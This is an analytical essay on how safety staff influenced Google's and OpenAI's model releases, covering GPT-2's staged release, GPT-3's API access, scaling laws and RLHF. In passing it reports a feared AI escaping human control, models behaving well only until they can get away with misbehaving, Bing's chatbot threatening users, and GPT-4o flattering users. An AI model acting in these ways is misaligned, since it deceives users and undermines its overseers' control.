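Within about a month of ChatGPT's release, Gennai was discussing a lower standard for fairness. This suggests that safety review was not the main reason for Google's delay. ChatGPT's release did not make Google's model any less likely to mislead people or repeat stereotypes, so if safety had been the main reason, Google would have improved Bard until it met the old standard, or kept waiting.

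A reviewer could defend the change on the grounds that another chatbot may add less harm once millions of people are using a similar one. Google also told reviewers, in its risk framework, to consider the harm of not launching. But a standard that is lowered when a competitor launches can delay a product only until that launch.

If Google held back its chatbots to protect its reputation and search revenue, we would expect it to reverse course quickly once a rival's chatbot threatened search. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives worried a public AI failure could damage both. A chatbot that answers questions directly might also give people less reason to click on advertisements. In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, Suleyman denied that caution was the reason, arguing that Google's leaders "weren't willing to undermine their existing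 revenue streams and business models". He had left Google to start a competing company, so he had some reason to criticize it, but his explanation fits what happened. Once another company's chatbot threatened search, holding back LaMDA no longer protected that business. Mistakes would also be less embarrassing when a rival's product made them too, and employees said Google's leaders thought the public would be more forgiving if the company called its new products "experiments".

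Microsoft offers a rough comparison. Its ethicists and other employees warned about a planned chatbot ten months before Google's reviewers tried to stop Bard, but Microsoft released it anyway, before Bard came out. Like Google, Microsoft had AI policies and staff whose job was to raise such objections. It had also withdrawn a chatbot called Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into praising Hitler, so it knew how badly a release could go. But it had a much smaller search business to protect. It also had early access to OpenAI's technology, which makes the comparison imperfect.

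Doubts about quality probably mattered too. A Google spokesman told the Journal that a big gap separated a research prototype from a product people could safely use every day, and the LaMDA results support him. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's writing model produced dull sentences full of clichés. If quality had been the only obstacle, Google would have launched once the model was good enough. Google said it had improved LaMDA's accuracy and safety over the years, but the internal complaints about Bard suggest that it was still well short of what employees expected. ChatGPT may have changed Google's idea of "good enough", without making the company care less about safety, by showing that people would use a chatbot that sometimes invented facts.

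Google also held back Imagen, which posed little obvious threat to search advertising, so revenue does not explain everything. According to a former employee, Google's engineers often had trouble getting access to its most advanced models before the code red, and began by experimenting with other companies' systems. When people on its product teams explained why Google was slow to launch AI, they tended to mention its public commitment to ethics. They may have been wrong about the cause, but they experienced the caution as a real obstacle.

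Most plausibly, safety staff supplied reasons for waiting, and fear of embarrassment made executives willing to accept them. Following the reviewers' advice also seemed to protect the business until ChatGPT came out. After that, it meant falling further behind, and executives overruled them. Without the reviewers, Google may well have allowed a public demo of Meena or LaMDA. It is much less likely that they alone kept Google from launching a major chatbot for three years, since executives had commercial reasons to hesitate and the technology was still unreliable.

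Google kept up its faster pace after the emergency. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a type of document its own Ethical AI team had introduced. A spokesperson did not answer when Fortune asked whether Google had given the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute for testing. The British institute had evaluated earlier versions of Gemini.

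## OpenAI's restricted releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3

Google and DeepMind mostly held their language models back without much public argument, but OpenAI publicly announced that it was withholding GPT-2. The announcement, on 14 February 2019, described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version because people might misuse the full one. It then released the larger versions in steps over nine months. GPT-3 followed in 2020, but only as a service on computers that OpenAI controlled, and customers soon had to pay for it.

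Safety staff argued for restricting both GPT-2 and GPT-3. It is much harder to tell how much their arguments mattered for GPT-3, because restricting it let OpenAI charge for access, while restricting GPT-2 earned the company nothing directly.

### Why OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2

AI researchers usually publish a trained model with the paper that describes it, so that others can check the results and build on them. OpenAI released the first GPT in 2018 but restricted the release of GPT-2. It explained the change in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warning that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam or phishing messages.

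In February 2018, about a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2, a group of academics and OpenAI employees published a report on malicious uses of AI, which asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. Two months later OpenAI issued a charter saying it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing in the future". The charter also committed OpenAI to working at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough.

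Miles Brundage, lead author of the report on malicious uses, had joined OpenAI's policy team by the time the lab announced GPT-2. He wrote the announcement with Jack Clark, who led policy; Dario and Daniela Amodei; Ilya Sutskever; and the researchers Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu.

In his Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane reconstructs the decision from interviews with OpenAI staff. A senior employee whom he calls Cameron said people inside the lab spent 2018 playing with GPT-2 and wondering whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the new year, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit. He sent colleagues samples that had worked on the first try, which alarmed them further. In January, Google researchers described a related system and listed "generating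 realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron assumed Google would say little about the risks and wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first.

Cameron also said the decision was partly symbolic. He argued that it would be too late if the field changed its publication habits only once models were dangerous, so OpenAI might as well begin while the change would "seem like a big joke". He said this in 2020, when he had reason to make the decision look far-sighted. But OpenAI had called the policy an experiment in its original announcement, and admitted it was not sure the policy was right.

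Without these people, OpenAI would probably have published the full model, since it had published the previous one and other researchers expected it to. But nobody senior seems to have resisted them. The advocates of caution included some of the people who ran the research, and OpenAI was still a non-profit with no GPT-2 product to delay. The episode shows that safety-minded people can restrict a release when they already hold authority and the lab gives up little by being cautious. Google's reviewers were in a much harder position in 2023.

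### What OpenAI learned by waiting

OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November. This staged release let it watch how people used each version before it published a larger one. It also gave the larger versions early to research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

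*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) described the results. Most of its main authors worked at OpenAI and so were assessing their own employer's policy, but they reported findings both for and against it.

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times story and let it write the rest. They picked the three or four most readable of every twenty attempts. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and the two larger versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. Kreps and McCain then repeated the study without picking the best samples, as a spammer working at scale would have to. Credibility scores out of ten rose from 6.07 for the 355-million version to 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. Many readers noticed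 factual errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

OpenAI took the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. The gap also suggests that the model it released in August already had most of the full model's persuasive power. By November other groups had also released larger models, so holding back the full GPT-2 for the last few weeks can have protected little. OpenAI said it kept to its plan anyway to give the field a complete test case, which fits what Cameron said about symbolism.

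Detection proved harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its best detector recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. If only one post in a hundred came from a machine, and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag roughly five human posts for every machine-written one. OpenAI thought a working system might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It published the detector, knowing that this would also help people trying to evade it.

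OpenAI's staff monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 and a few explicit plans, but no malicious code or large-scale abuse. Those involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues believed press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion. OpenAI may therefore have created some of the interest in misuse that it was trying to guard against.

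The monitoring could not detect what a government or a skilled criminal group was doing in private. The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing until it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. The capability OpenAI feared was real, but few of the people it could observe were both willing and able to use it. OpenAI's fears about this model were probably too strong.

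### Publicity, access and replication

Most academic specialists in language processing disliked the decision. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summed up their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it back to get attention. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl observed that OpenAI could now inflate its achievement, prevent anyone from replicating it and talk about saving the world.

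OpenAI certainly got attention. The announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and in November The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) still described the model more bluntly than OpenAI had. But the charge of publicity-seeking is hard to test because, as Shevlane points out, a powerful new capability brings a lab both credit and risk. Any lab that warns about its own model will sound boastful, whether or not it is sincere. The private worry of 2018, before there was an audience for it, suggests that OpenAI's staff meant what they said, though they may also have enjoyed the coverage.

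Whether GPT-2 was a notable advance depends on the test. One researcher joked that it must be dangerous because it had improved by 0.8 on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, in a test using Wikipedia articles. The score had fallen from 18.3 to about 17.5, where lower is better. On another test, which requires understanding a whole passage to predict its last word, OpenAI reported a fall from 99 to 8.6. GPT-2 used familiar methods, but its ability to stay coherent over a page was new. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model on this ground, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

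Independent researchers had a better complaint, which was that OpenAI had denied most of them access to the full GPT-2 model even though they considered themselves well placed to find its faults. OpenAI offered them the smaller versions and a large collection of text generated by all four versions. This was enough to build a detector, but not to see how the full model would respond to a new prompt. OpenAI gave the full model to four partners it had chosen itself, after long negotiations over legal terms. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors wouldn't fear losing it if they published unflattering results. OpenAI created no such board for GPT-2 or GPT-3.

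Critics also predicted that somebody would soon rebuild the model. An assistant professor at New York University thought one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two. Shevlane puts the computing cost at roughly $25,000 to $50,000, and a team in Google's cloud business was keen to help with replications for free. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

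OpenAI had expected this. It had claimed only that its policy would limit who could copy the model at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. Several groups did cooperate. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of GROVER, a model for writing and detecting fake news, and the start-up Hugging Face decided against releasing a large model of its own. Shevlane calls the result a partial success and estimates that a malicious user had to wait four to seven months before downloading something close to the full GPT-2. The delay was modest, but it can be measured, unlike most of the effects claimed for inside influence.

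### GPT-3 as a paid service

GPT-3, which came out of OpenAI's research on scaling, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI gave selected outsiders access to it through an application programming interface (API). A developer's software sends text to OpenAI's servers, along with a private key that identifies the account, and the model runs there and returns a reply. The developer never receives the model's parameters, or weights.

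OpenAI can therefore see what people send, limit how much they use, refuse an application it dislikes and cancel the key of anyone who breaks its rules. It can do none of this once somebody has downloaded a model. The arrangement also lets OpenAI charge each customer by use.

When OpenAI launched GPT-3 as a paid service, the first reason it gave for not publishing the model was that sales would help pay for its research, including work on safety and policy. It also said that GPT-3 was too large for most outsiders to run, and that controlling access would make it easier to respond to misuse. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and in September 2020 OpenAI gave it an exclusive licence to GPT-3.

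Karen Hao's reporting shows more conflict. According to SuperSummary's study guide to her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, safety staff thought the interface particularly dangerous because GPT-3 was good at writing code. They feared that such a system might rewrite its own code and escape human control. OpenAI released the interface anyway. Safety staff continued to ask for tighter controls after the release, but managers largely overruled them.

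Hao's chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025) portrays Amodei as wanting to speed up the development of AI while slowing its adoption. This position was hard to hold inside OpenAI. Once the company had paid for an enormous model, the staff responsible for revenue had a strong reason to sell access, and safety staff who had supported building it could only argue about the terms.

These disagreements were also about power. The Decoder, summarising reporting by Sam Altman's biographer Keach Hagey, describes personal slights and a fight between Amodei and Greg Brockman over control of the language projects. Amodei and several colleagues left within months to found Anthropic, so both sides later had a reputation to defend. Still, OpenAI's explanation and Hao's account are fairly consistent. Everyone agreed that OpenAI should keep the weights, but the safety staff mostly lost the arguments about how soon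 to sell access and how strictly to police it.

Access control did prove useful. In 2021 OpenAI learned that players of AI Dungeon, a text game that the start-up Latitude had built on GPT-3, were producing sexual stories about children. Because Latitude depended on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI was able to press it to filter them. But to build automatic filters, OpenAI needed people to read and label violent and abusive text, and it hired them in Kenya through a contractor. According to SuperSummary, they were paid between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, and the work was psychologically devastating for many of them.

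OpenAI also relaxed its controls over time. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries. Experience may have justified this, since OpenAI said it had built better safeguards by then. The change also brought in more customers.

### Which habits spread

The GPT-2 release started much discussion about publication. The Partnership on AI, a group of technology companies, universities and charities, hosted a dinner on the subject with OpenAI in 2019 and then began a project to write norms for responsible publication. Salesforce, a software company, tried an early version of the process on the language model CTRL and decided to publish the model. In 2021 the Partnership made nonbinding recommendations that researchers, their managers and conferences consider possible harms earlier and more openly.

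In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, including possible harms to society. It is unclear how much OpenAI influenced this decision. The argument over GPT-2 had made the subject familiar, but the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues had proposed something similar in March 2018, eleven months before GPT-2, and many researchers were also worried about biased systems and surveillance. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist the following year. Shevlane, who studied the conference rules along with both OpenAI releases, found "some minor successes" and slow progress overall.

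Other groups responded by making models more open. Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 to himself, co-founded EleutherAI in 2020, a volunteer group that set out to build a public alternative to GPT-3. It published a model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion in early 2022. In July 2022 BigScience, an international research project, released BLOOM, which was about as large as GPT-3. Some attempts at caution also failed. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

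A freely downloadable equivalent of GPT-3's size took about two years to appear, several times longer than one for GPT-2. Withholding the weights worked much better for GPT-3 because training a replacement cost far more than a student or small laboratory could afford, not because researchers had become more willing to cooperate.

Leading sellers of language models, including OpenAI and later Anthropic and Google, usually offered their best models through a controlled interface. The safety argument for this is sound, and OpenAI's staff had made a version of it before the company had anything to sell, so they did not invent it as an excuse. But a company that wanted to charge for its model and keep it from competitors would choose the same arrangement even without any safety staff. Altman's concern about corporate espionage, which SuperSummary also mentions, was another reason to choose it.

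Developers were less likely to adopt the parts of the 2019 experiment that brought in no money. Few published a model's weights in stages over many months, and none let a neutral board choose its outside testers. Meta made its money from advertising and had little to lose by giving models away, and in 2022 it offered researchers the weights of a model as large as GPT-3. How a company makes money seems to predict its openness better than how much it worries about misuse. OpenAI's safety staff probably hastened the move to closed models and gave it a respectable justification, but it is doubtful that they caused it.

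In 2023, OpenAI declined to disclose the size or design of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. After GPT-2, it did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. Some months earlier, the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek had led Altman to say that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. Before the August release, OpenAI's researchers trained the new model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, much as the Middlebury group had trained GPT-2 to write propaganda.

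## Safety researchers' part in scaling laws and RLHF

Some of the safety staff who argued over the terms of GPT-3's release had also helped to build it. Between 2017 and 2022, OpenAI researchers who worried about advanced AI did much of the work on two advances behind ChatGPT. One was scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. The other was turning RLHF, or training on people's judgements, into a practical method. Critics of trying to steer labs from inside see this work as the approach's main drawback, because it suggests that worried employees sped up the development of the technology they feared.

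### Who did the work and why

Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked at OpenAI, led the research on scaling laws with Sam McCandlish. Their 2020 paper with colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, credits Dario Amodei with guidance throughout the project. Tom Brown helped write the training software and was first author of the GPT-3 paper four months later. Brown and Amodei had also worked with Paul Christiano on RLHF in 2017, in a joint project with Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

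Other researchers supplied essential parts. A team at Google invented the transformer, and Alec Radford created the first GPT at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment. The safety-minded group took over an existing line of research and pushed it further than most of their colleagues thought worthwhile.

In a recorded conversation among the founders of Anthropic, Amodei said RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because smaller models were not smart enough for it to work. Chris Olah added that the scaling research took place in a safety team Amodei had started. Its members thought that forecasting AI trends would help other people take those trends, and safety, seriously.

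Anthropic's founders sell large models, so they have an obvious reason to remember scaling as safety work. Amodei gave a slightly different account to Fortune (2023). He said his group believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power, with "almost no end to this", and that scaling alone would not give a model good values. In this account, the group's faith in scaling did not depend on its plans for RLHF. The introduction to the 2020 paper on scaling laws also describes the work as a study of performance and does not mention safety.

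The safety motive for RLHF is much better documented. In the introduction to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that a system given a simplified goal may pursue it in ways its designers do not want, and they linked this to warnings about advanced AI by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell. They published the paper five years before ChatGPT's release, so they did not write this rationale to defend ChatGPT.

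### What the scaling laws predicted

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its loss is a measure of error that rises when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan and McCandlish's team trained many models, from tiny ones up to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. If a developer chooses the best model size for each budget, the curve is:

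L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much computing power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that with exponents this small, huge increases in computing power can produce only modest reductions in loss. It also cautions that such a law is a local fit to experiments, and different experiments can give different slopes.

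The important discovery was that these returns, though poor, were steady. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve flattening at the top of their range. They also found that a model's shape, such as how many layers it had, mattered very little if the total number of parameters stayed the same. A lab could therefore train small models, extend the line and estimate a much larger model's loss before paying to train it. The loss also fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, so going from 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion should multiply the loss by about 0.70, as long as the model has enough data.

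Nobody could use the formula to predict what a model with 30% less loss would be able to do. Brown, Mann and colleagues had to train GPT-3 to find out, as they describe in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its kind, and it could often perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The dates and the shared authors suggest that the scaling laws helped to justify the expense. The laws greatly reduced the main financial risk, which was that a very large model would be hardly better than a medium-sized one.

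OpenAI published the scaling laws in January 2020, less than a year after it withheld the full GPT-2. Its staff had thought carefully about how spammers might use the model's weights. The scaling laws would have been far more useful to a competitor than those weights, but OpenAI released them without a staged process.

### What Chinchilla corrected

Part of the advice turned out to be wrong. The 2020 analysis recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about five times as large and use only twice the data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against data. Loss falls slightly faster with more data than with more parameters, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the analysis favoured bigger models once it accounted for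 the compute that extra data uses.

DeepMind tested more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate as compute increases. With ten times the compute, a model should be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times the data. To check this, DeepMind trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same compute as its 280-billion-parameter Gopher and four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. It was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. Developers now often go well beyond 20, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

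Chinchilla matters to the argument about acceleration because it shows how quickly another lab could improve on the original scaling laws. Other researchers had also come close to those laws beforehand. A 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), states the main idea in its title, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. Someone would probably have worked out the laws for large language models within a few years.

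Acting on them was more unusual. In February 2020 Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as GPT-2 had a year earlier. If other companies had kept growing their models at that rate, one would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, less than a year after OpenAI did. This is a crude guess, since each step costs much more than the last and GPT-2 may have prompted some of the growth. By the end of 2021, at least three other organisations had built models larger than GPT-3, but they had seen its results first. The safety-minded researchers who led GPT-3 plausibly caused very large language models to arrive some months earlier, perhaps a year.

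### How RLHF works

Christiano and his co-authors wanted to train systems to do things people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. Others, including Riad Akrour and colleagues in 2012, had already learned rewards from people's preferences, but only for much simpler problems. In 2017, Christiano's team made the method work with deep neural networks, in Atari games and with simulated robots.

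The agent, the system in training, begins by acting more or less at random. Software shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that agrees with such choices. The agent then learns to earn high scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies more clips for people to compare. The reward model turns scores into a predicted choice with this formula:

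P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a person will prefer A about 73% of the time. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. In this example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person picks A and about 1.31 if she picks B. Training lowers the total loss by adjusting the scores to better predict what people choose. Chess ratings use the same principle to predict who will win.

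The contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most tasks. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that nobody had to define a backflip mathematically.

Applying the method to language models took several more years. Christiano tried an early version in mid-2017, but the models of the time were too weak. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind. Christiano ran the team until the start of 2021, when Leike, who had moved to OpenAI, took over.

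### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, the team's best-known result. GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, so it might respond to a question by writing more questions. OpenAI retrained GPT-3 in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and many that the contractors had made up themselves. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.
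2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, averaging the loss over all the pairs in a ranking.
3. The model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to raise its score.

In the last step, OpenAI penalised the new model for drifting away from the model produced by the first step. It subtracted from each answer's score a constant multiplied by the logarithm of the new model's probability of giving that answer divided by the earlier model's. Without the penalty, training could produce strange answers that the reward model scored highly but people disliked, because the reward model only approximates human judgement.

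Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training for the full-sized InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

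GPT-3 was a weak baseline in one respect, since nobody had trained it to follow instructions. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic. It could also treat a false premise as true. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories and mentioned what "some experts" believed.

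Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models, at least for the kinds of work OpenAI's customers wanted. A safety researcher could use this to argue for moving money away from scaling, but it could also appeal to a sales manager as a cheap way to make an existing product much better. OpenAI could also pay for both alignment and larger models without contradicting the results.

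### Christiano's defence

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with a similar method, in November 2022. Two months later Christiano defended his earlier work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He had never expected RLHF to be enough to make very powerful AI safe. He thought people would fail to spot some harmful actions, and that a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But the more ambitious methods he favoured also relied on learning from expensive human judgement. Before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought such learning was impractical, so they took no interest in the harder problems that would follow once it worked.

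He argued that somebody had to build the simple version first, so that researchers could see how it failed in practice and more easily persuade colleagues to work on the remaining problems.

On the downsides, he said that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. He argued that as RLHF became more valuable, somebody else was more certain to develop it. He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or an equally good method without him. He also expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to progress to be small, because they were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up.

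Christiano also doubted that it was wise to slow AI by keeping it unhelpful. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes would hurt more and voters would resist new ones. He thought that if labs left easy improvements unused, people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would later come in a more sudden burst. He expected safety researchers to do most of their useful work on systems close to being dangerous, and preferred to reach that stage gradually.

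### The replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought previous chatbots had failed mainly because companies could not stop them from saying embarrassing things, and that RLHF gave companies that control. He also recalled that defenders of the research had earlier called it valuable because nobody else was likely to do it soon, so they could not easily claim later that somebody else would have done it anyway.

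Another commenter put the point more sharply, arguing that Christiano's work on RLHF achieved nothing if RLHF was inevitable and did harm if it was not. Christiano's side reasonably answered that most research matters because it makes something happen earlier. Having RLHF a year sooner would bring forward both the commercial gains and the alignment research that builds on it, so the two have to be weighed against each other. But a defender must then assume the same head start when counting the benefits as when counting the harms.

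*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* criticised the assumption that others would soon have done the same work. Few people were doing cutting-edge machine-learning research, and they faced little market pressure before ChatGPT, so even an easy and valuable idea might have gone unused for years. The record partly supports this criticism. Apart from OpenAI, the labs that had adopted RLHF for chatbots by 2022 included Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff ran, and DeepMind, where Irving worked and safety researchers helped to build Sparrow. Neither example is good evidence that a purely commercial lab would have adopted RLHF.

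The claim that imitation works nearly as well is easier to check. In OpenAI's own tests, contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate good answers. That is a clear advantage, although it doesn't show how much more customers would pay. But for most of 2022, one of the models OpenAI was selling was trained more simply, by imitating the outputs that people had rated most highly. Google's LaMDA also improved by learning from people's labels without RLHF. Companies could evidently improve their models somewhat with these alternatives, though they relied on human ratings too.

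Habryka saw new evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to insult and threaten its users. One popular guess was that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he took its behaviour to show that a chatbot trained that way was not commercially viable. Others in the thread thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because it repeated itself in a way that LaMDA did not. The guess about its training remained too uncertain to settle the question.

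Christiano conceded two points that weaken his case. First, he accepted that safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF, since much of the follow-up research did not work well until later. He had expected more advanced techniques, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to begin working on fairly small versions of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about a hundred in model size. Second, he thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned their part in training large language models, not RLHF.

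### How much faster?

In a footnote, Christiano guessed that he had been among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a per cent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of the $200 billion to $500 billion he thought companies were investing each year. He later raised the $10 billion by half, after analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. Christiano was willing to accept the 2% to 5% increase, but he put the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka put it at eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly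 into building powerful AI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks.

The critic's estimate is several times the defender's, but both are measured in weeks. Habryka was at least as worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, an effect that neither estimate includes. Google's reviewers were discussing a lower standard for fairness within about a month of ChatGPT's launch. A few weeks' difference in when powerful AI arrives may matter less than a lasting change in how carefully the largest companies release it.

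Nobody can check these figures. ChatGPT was free, had a simple chat window and used a better underlying model than the GPT-3 of 2020, so its popularity does not measure the value of RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT became famous mainly because the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and that GPT-4 would soon have made this obvious. Adding up everybody's influence also counts the same achievement more than once. If a company needed both of its founders, each can truthfully say that it would not exist without her, and together they get credit for two companies. The people making the estimates also knew each other and had taken sides years earlier.

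The RLHF researchers probably sped up AI only slightly, and much of their work would have happened within a few years without them. The charge of speeding up AI is stronger against those who led the scaling work. They set out to build the largest language model in the world and believed before most of the field that it would work, so faster progress was not a side effect of what they did.

### Whether the alignment gain lasted

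Developers still use RLHF to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant, with variations such as having another AI model make some of the comparisons. Since late 2024 they have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers, for example by testing whether code passes its tests. This training makes models better at hard problems and does not require a person to judge each answer.

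RLHF's main weakness, which Christiano described from the beginning, is that people reward what looks good to them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. OpenAI said that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

Christiano later added to his post that he still thought RLHF was great, but that people overestimated how differently it made systems behave compared with other training methods. If he is right, RLHF sped up AI less than its critics fear and did less for safety than its supporters hoped. Amodei told his co-founders that he still saw safety and scaling as intertwined.

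### What the work earned its authors

Olah's account of the scaling research implies that safety staff would be listened to if they could predict where AI was going, and at OpenAI they were listened to. The Anthropic founders remember themselves there as "the blob of people that were making things work". Amodei became vice president of research and led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so probably few people at the company had more say over how it used its computers. His website still lists him as a co-inventor of RLHF.

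The safety researchers had much less say over what happened to the results, as they found when OpenAI began to sell access to GPT-3. Their work on large models served as a credential when Amodei and several of the others left to found Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the founders described their new team as known for work like GPT-3 and scaling laws, as well as for research on safety.

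The alignment team that stayed at OpenAI gained a more ordinary influence. It had contractors, computing time and a method that went into the company's products, which few safety researchers could claim in 2022. It also had to make that method suit the product. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first. When they judged the finished InstructGPT, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers said this was what they really cared about. The researchers left the question of when a model should refuse a customer for later work.

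## OpenAI's release reviews for GPT-4 and ChatGPT

OpenAI had to decide which requests GPT-4 should refuse. The model finished training in August 2022 and reached the public in March 2023. In those seven months, OpenAI tested and retrained it, and shared a review board with Microsoft that was supposed to check risky releases. Safety staff therefore had a formal place in the process, which employees at most technology companies lack. But in the same period, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with far less preparation, and Microsoft tried GPT-4 on users in India, reportedly without the review board's approval.

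### Testing GPT-4

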